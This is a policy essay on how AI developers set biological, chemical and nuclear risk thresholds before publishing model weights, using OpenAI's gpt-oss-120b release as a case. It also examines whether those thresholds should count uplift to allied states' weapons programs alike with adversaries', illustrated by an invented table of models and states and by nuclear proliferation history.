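OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 is the clearest example of a developer applying its threshold before publishing weights. OpenAI found that the model as released did not reach its "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity. It also fine-tuned the model to test whether an attacker could bring it to that level, and considered whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

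OpenAI's researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, giving it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of closed and open models.

The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High" in both areas. OpenAI thought gpt-oss might increase biological capabilities slightly compared with other open models but would not advance the frontier much, and it published the weights.

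The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgment of o3. The margin may also have been small. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology because it could not rule out that the system had reached that level.

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. OpenAI improved the test by adding training data and a new evaluation, and by clarifying its assumptions about the cost of fine-tuning and about attackers with few resources.

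OpenAI's test resembled an attack by a skilled AI laboratory more than one by a state weapons program. It did not include a weapons institute's own experimental records or its specialists, who could work with the model for months. OpenAI tested the model on sets of questions and exercises, which do not show what those specialists would achieve with it.

The result is also limited because OpenAI tested whether the model reached "High", a threshold about novices. A model below "High" is very unlikely to reach "Critical", but it could still save experts time on an existing weapon. The test therefore supports OpenAI's claim that it followed its framework, but it is weaker evidence that gpt-oss adds nothing to a state program.

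Measuring that would probably require a government's help, because most of the relevant data and the specialists' work is secret. Meta acknowledges that assessing certain catastrophic risks will have to involve government officials. An American company would presumably ask the American government, whose laboratories could then learn how useful the model was to them before anyone else had it.

According to the LessWrong critique, misuse of OpenAI's models is relatively low-stakes, at least for hosted models, because the company could withdraw a model once it noticed small-scale misuse. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss in this way because its weights are already public.

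### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit in the American Diffusion Rule. Training gpt-oss-120b probably took fewer than 10^25.

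Developers of models above the limit must assess CBRN risks whether or not they publish the weights. The code lets signatories set their own risk levels and has no separate threshold for open release. But under the code, their safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and suit how they release the model, which is a demanding standard for published weights.

Signatories also have to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them. This duty does not apply if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. Signatories must judge the risk acceptable before they publish the weights.

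The code's description of CBRN risk refers to "malicious actors" without naming any states, which leaves developers to decide which governments count. A developer could include every government that builds CBRN weapons, or decide that North Korea's nuclear program is malicious and France's is not. The AI Act itself exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, including those of European governments.

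### Whether the silence about states was deliberate

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably considered states before leaving them out of their thresholds. Anthropic wrote a state-program threshold and removed it eleven months later. In its changelog, Anthropic calls the February 2026 version a comprehensive rewrite, so the removal was probably deliberate, but it doesn't give a reason. OpenAI specified non-state actors, and Google limited its CBRN levels to actors without large resources.

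Meta's treatment of states looks more like unfinished work. The company says it considered states but has not yet said what it concluded about them. It expects to update its framework as the understanding of catastrophic risk develops, "including related to state actors".

Developers might focus on smaller groups because a rich state has its own experts, and because a company without access to secret programs can't easily measure how much a model would help them. There could also be a commercial reason. These companies sell or offer their models to governments, and a threshold that treated all state programs alike would count help with their own customers' weapons work. The companies don't say which of these reasons, if any, influenced the wording.

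OpenAI or Google could therefore publish a model's weights while following its own rules, without ever measuring how much the weights would help a large weapons program make a weapon it already knows how to make. Meta would have to consider at least some of that help, but only the part that counts as "net new" under its rule.

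## Does open release force a developer to treat all states' weapons programs alike?

Open release doesn't force a developer to hold every state's weapons program to the same limit, because the developer can still choose whose gains count as a reason not to publish a model's weights. Some argue that it does, because the developer can't stop any state from using the model once the weights are public. Developers may have left countries out of their thresholds simply for convenience.

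### From equal access to equal treatment

The argument has four steps:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every state with enough computing power can run the same model.
2. The developer cannot then let one state use the model for weapons work and stop another.
3. A limit that cannot tell states apart has to apply to all of them.
4. The developer's threshold must therefore be neutral, meaning that it counts uplift to every state's weapons program alike, whoever the state's allies are.

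*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Microsoft's July 2026 industry letter supporting open release, concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The argument fails at its third step, because "apply to all of them" can mean two things. A decision to publish applies to every state, since the developer makes it once for everyone. But that doesn't require the developer to give every state's gains the same weight when deciding. For example, a government at war can't stop enemy submarines from hearing a shipping forecast it broadcasts to its own merchant ships, but it can decide whether to broadcast by considering only how much the forecast would help the submarines.

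Open release gives states roughly equal access to a model, since they can all download the same weights, but they benefit unequally because they differ in their chips, skills, materials and alternatives to the model. Even if two states benefited equally, the developer would still have to judge whether the two gains were equally harmful, and it can't determine that from how the weights spread. It might think a French warhead makes war less likely and a North Korean one makes it more likely, or that every new warhead is dangerous.

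A developer can also adopt a neutral threshold without publishing anything, as Anthropic did with its 2025 limit on help to state programs.

### A decision rule and four invented states

Let U(m, s) be the uplift that model m gives state s, and let t(s) be the most uplift the developer will accept for that state.

- To host the model, the developer needs U(m, s) ≤ t(s) for every state it admits.
- To publish the model, it needs U(m, s) ≤ t(s) for every state able to use it.

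Publishing the weights changes which states the developer has to check, but it doesn't change t(s). It can also raise U(m, s), because a state with the weights can remove safeguards that a host would keep in place. A careful host would also check some states it doesn't intend to admit, since they may get access through someone else's account.

Under a neutral rule, the developer sets the same limit on weapons uplift, t(s), for every state s. Under an adversary-only rule, the developer applies that limit to adversaries and sets none for allies.

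Suppose the developer measures uplift as the number of months a model would save a nuclear weapons program, and sets a limit of six months. The table gives invented figures for three models and four states. For a state without a program, the figure is the number of months the model would save if the state started one.

| Months saved | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally with a mature program | 1 | 2 | 2 |
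| Adversary with a mature program | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ally without a program | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Adversary without a program | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Neutral rule | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| Adversary-only rule | Publish | Withhold | Publish |

Model A saves nobody more than five months, so the developer can publish it under either rule. Model B is a good general tutor, and both of the states without programs badly need one. It would save one of the adversaries 15 months, so both rules forbid publication, regardless of the 14 months it would save the ally.

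Model C is useful mainly to a state that already has plenty of computing power and an advanced civilian nuclear industry. The ally without a program has both, but the adversary without a program has neither because of sanctions. Only that ally gains more than six months, so the neutral rule forbids publication and the adversary-only rule allows it.

The two rules give different results only if the limit is at least as high as the largest gain to any adversary but lower than the largest gain to an ally. For Model C, that means a limit of at least 4 months but less than 12. With a limit of 3 months, the developer would withhold Model C under both rules, and with a limit of 12 it would publish under both. For Models A and B, the rules give the same result at any limit, because an adversary gains more from them than any ally does.

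The developer can also set a looser limit for allies rather than no limit. It could publish Model C if that limit were 18 months of uplift, but not if it were nine.

Publication is all or nothing, and an adversary-only developer loses most from this in the case of Model B. If its customer checks were good enough, it could host the model, admit both allies and refuse both adversaries. It can't choose who gets published weights, so it has to withhold them, and its allies go without a copy they could run themselves.

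Cases like Model C may be uncommon. Japan is perhaps the closest real match to the ally in the example. It has a large nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium, but no weapons program. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) discuss whether it might seriously consider building nuclear weapons. But Japan's engineers could probably manage with little help from a language model, while a poorer adversary with few specialists might need a great deal, so the case would look more like Model B.

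Export controls on chips and nuclear materials make cases like Model C more likely. The more effectively these controls hold adversaries back, the more often an ally will be the state that gains most from a published model.

A developer would also have to recognize such a case. If it tested only what a generic team of skilled people could do with a model, it would get a single number and couldn't tell Model B from Model C. It would need separate estimates for particular countries, even rough ones.

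### Meta's case that democracies come out ahead

Meta argues that open release is good for democracies on balance, not that it helps every state equally. In a July 2024 letter quoted by Time, Mark Zuckerberg said that closing models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". He thought most technology companies' security was too weak to stop China from stealing their weights. He argued that if every developer kept its models closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups and universities would go without. Clegg, writing for Meta four months later, added that widely used American models would serve the strategic interests of the United States and its closest allies.

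Zuckerberg extended the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026. He expects defenders against misuse to have more computing power than attackers, so they should get more out of the same models. He also expects defenders to have better models in some cases.

Others have described benefits of open models to the United States and its allies. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the US military could adapt open models to uses that commercial suppliers neglect, and could hire one company to maintain an AI tool that another had built, which is hard when the original developer keeps the weights. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary. NTIA thinks open American models could strengthen ties with friendly economies that actively support open AI, such as South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France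 and Poland.

This is a net-advantage argument. It compares democracies' total gain from a release with their adversaries' gain, so it can support publishing a model that fails both of the rules above. Suppose the developer has set a limit of six months, and a model would save the ally without a program 30 months and the adversary without one 10 months. The allies gain more, but the adversary still gets its weapon 10 months sooner, which exceeds the limit.

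Comparing how much each side gains makes sense when relative strength matters most. For example, if two rival air forces both get better maintenance software, the one with more aircraft may gain more. The comparison makes less sense for weapons of mass destruction, because an ally's extra warhead might deter an attack but can't reverse the damage if one happens.

Zuckerberg's point about computing power is strongest for cybersecurity, where defenders can use it to find and repair flaws, and weaker for biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the industry letter on July 27, 2026, and questioned whether broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense would take years even in the best case. Anthropic sells hosted models and, like Meta, has a commercial interest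 in the debate. But laboratories and factories need time to produce a vaccine, however much computing power they have.

For biology, Zuckerberg wants governments to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips, so his position combines open weights with selective restrictions on hardware. He adds that if harmful examples start to appear, "we should adjust our strategy", though Meta could do that only for later models.

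Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out mathematically when a release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries. If a developer withholds a model, each group will still find a substitute eventually, perhaps by stealing one or waiting for a foreign release. Commey assumes a group finds one at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after T years is e^(−λT). If the model is worth q to the group, publishing it immediately raises the group's expected capability after T years by q × e^(−λT).

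Commey's baseline rates of finding a substitute for the model are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publication adds 0.39q to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50q to the defenders'. Defenders gain more because they would have waited longer for a substitute. If the rates are instead 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much as defenders. Adversaries can also gain more even when they find substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful to them than to defenders.

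If an adversary already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model only deprives defenders of it. This is probably the best version of Meta's argument in the case of China, but it doesn't apply to an adversary without a comparable model.

Commey's figures are illustrative assumptions, and the results are sensitive to them. He compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release, with or without safeguards, did best in about half of them. Giving defenders a head start before publication did best in 31%, and keeping the model under the developer's control did best in 18%. With a wider range of assumptions, the share for control rose to 32%. These shares aren't probabilities, but they show that the general argument can favor either release or control. Commey's defenders reduce harm by protecting people and systems. An allied weapons institute doesn't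 fit that description, so the defenders' gains can't show that uplift to an allied weapons program is harmless.

### Judging the model instead of its users

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* recommends assessing each model's risks and matching its release to them, instead of trying to keep particular actors away from public information. For example, only vetted researchers might get a model that could help design biological weapons, while anyone could download a lower-risk one. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose release tiers based on demonstrated safety and context. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is stricter, calling it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

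Whoever assesses a model under these proposals has to imagine some users, because a model is dangerous only in the hands of someone who might misuse it. Just Security acknowledges that this risk varies by actor. The proposals look neutral because the developer never has to ask which country a user comes from, but someone assessing Model C would still have to decide whether to count the ally's 12 months against it.

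*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes these imagined users explicit by profiling possible threat actors before a developer publishes a model. The developer then chooses between the two rules when it decides which actors to list. A developer that listed North Korea as a threat but not South Korea would be following an adversary-only rule, even though it reached a single verdict on the model.

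Commey calls a threshold that depends only on capability a coherent trigger but "an incomplete rule", because the right decision can differ between two equally capable models if the actors who want them have different substitutes.

A developer that judges the model can therefore count allies' gains, ignore them or give them less weight. It can't sort users by country after publication, but that would be true whatever it judged.

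### Counting only what adversaries gain

None of the four developers with published thresholds has announced a rule that counts only uplift to adversaries. Amodei's priorities partly support such a rule, since his main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. But he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, wherever they come from, and he doesn't propose ignoring uplift to allies.

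The idea has a longer history in nuclear policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), a research institute in Washington, the Bush administration no longer regarded nuclear weapons as a problem in themselves and focused instead on the character of the state that wanted them. Under a nuclear deal with India, the administration was changing global rules to accommodate the arsenal of a friendly democracy.

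Perkovich's *Democratic Bomb* (2006), a Carnegie Endowment brief, calls this strategy flawed and counterproductive. It argues that universal rules remain essential, and that strengthening them requires cooperation from major powers that disagree about democracy. This objection applies less directly to a company, which can set a private limit without Russia's or China's agreement. It would matter more if developers wanted their limits to become an international standard.

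For most of the nuclear age, the United States treated allied programs as harmful. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) describes how it used persuasion and coercion to keep allies as well as adversaries from acquiring nuclear weapons. When that failed, it tried to limit the growth of their arsenals or keep those arsenals opaque. Dalton (2026) names Italy and Sweden among the allies and partners that considered building a bomb but eventually gave up the idea.

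American policy had exceptions. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, notes that the United States tacitly accepted Israel's undeclared arsenal and secretly helped the French program in the 1970s. She asked 42 experts at American think tanks and universities about letting or helping allies acquire nuclear weapons. Twenty-one reported a negative outlook, 15 a mixed or increasingly positive one, and four a clearly positive one, while two said nobody in their circles discussed the idea. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more opposed than experts in grand strategy. The sample is small and entirely American, but it shows that even people who broadly agree on who their allies are disagree about whether an ally's acquiring nuclear weapons is harmful.

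The case for ignoring allied uplift is much weaker for biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban these weapons for every member and forbid members to help anyone else make them. Nearly all American allies belong to both. An ally with such a program would usually be breaking its treaty commitments, so a developer would have no lawful program to favor. Allies can still do defensive research, such as vaccine development, but helping with that isn't weapons uplift.

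The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats states differently, but it doesn't divide them into allies and adversaries. It recognizes five nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and forbids them to help any other state build nuclear weapons. That applies to helping Japan and Germany as well as Iran. The treaty binds governments, so a company could choose its own standard within the law, but a company that adopted the treaty's standard would count a Japanese nuclear weapon as a harm.

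### Allies that change sides

A practical reason to treat all states alike is that today's ally may become hostile while the weights are still in circulation. In 1967 the United States supplied a research reactor to Iran, then an ally under the Shah. After the 1979 revolution, Iran became an adversary and still had the reactor.

Some of Chevreuil's interviewees warned that friendship between states fluctuates. An ally might start a weapons program because it feared that the United States would abandon it, in which case the program would be a sign that the alliance was weakening. Once the ally had its own weapons, the United States would have less influence over it.

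The persistence of the weights may matter less than it seems when an ally changes sides. The former ally gains no new access, since adversaries could download the file all along, and a model published in 2026 will probably be badly outdated by 2040. But if the ally used the model to build a weapon before changing sides, the weapon could last for decades. The worry is therefore small for a mature program, whose arsenal would exist anyway, and larger for an ally that might get its first weapon while still an ally.

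A developer could account for the risk that an ally turns hostile without treating all states alike. It could set a limit only for allies it considered unreliable, or lower each ally's limit according to how likely that ally was to turn hostile. But such forecasts are difficult even for governments. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary situation, and the Shah fled five months later. A software company is unlikely to do better, which is an argument for setting some limit even for allies that seem dependable.

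A developer that hosts its model can cut off a state that stops being an ally, but it loses that ability once it publishes the weights. It therefore has reason to set a lower limit on uplift to allies' weapons programs when it publishes a model than when it hosts one. This pushes the developer toward treating states alike, but only partly, because the lowered limit for allies can still be higher than the limit for adversaries.

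### Allied programs that spread weapons

An ally's program can also help other states get weapons while the alliance lasts. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a contractor in the Netherlands, a NATO member. He used them in the nuclear program of Pakistan, which became an important American partner in the 1980s. His network later supplied nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

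Neighbors may respond to an ally's program by starting their own. Montgomery and Yoshihara point out that if South Korea acquired nuclear weapons, Japan would be the only major power in a dangerous region without them. The nuclear specialists Chevreuil interviewed also worried about accidents, miscalculation and the loss of American control over crisis escalation. Eleven of her interviewees warned that a double standard could lead non-aligned states to rebel against the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

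People who favor some allied programs dispute parts of this, arguing that more nuclear-armed allies would help deter China and Russia and reduce the burden on American forces. They can also cite the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make leaders behave more cautiously. If they are right, a developer that withheld Model C because it would help an ally would prevent a benefit.

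A more modest reply is that a published model would rarely determine whether an ally built a bomb. Governments like Japan's have not built one for political reasons, not for lack of engineers, so the 12 months in the table might never matter. But some of Chevreuil's interviewees thought an ally would need strong American protection for at least a decade while it developed its weapons. A model that saved a year would shorten that exposed period and could make the political decision to build slightly more attractive.

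A developer that limits only uplift to adversaries can still account for leaks from allies' programs. If it thinks an adversary is likely to steal or buy technology from an ally's program, it can add that indirect help to the adversary's uplift. It can do the same if it expects an ally's program to provoke a hostile neighbor into starting its own, as long as it counts the neighbor's new program as a gain to the neighbor.

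A rule that restricts weapons uplift only for adversaries would not cover harms that arise among allies, such as an accident with an allied warhead or a chain of allies arming in response to one another. A developer that worries about either needs some limit on uplift to allies, whether it hosts the model or publishes it.
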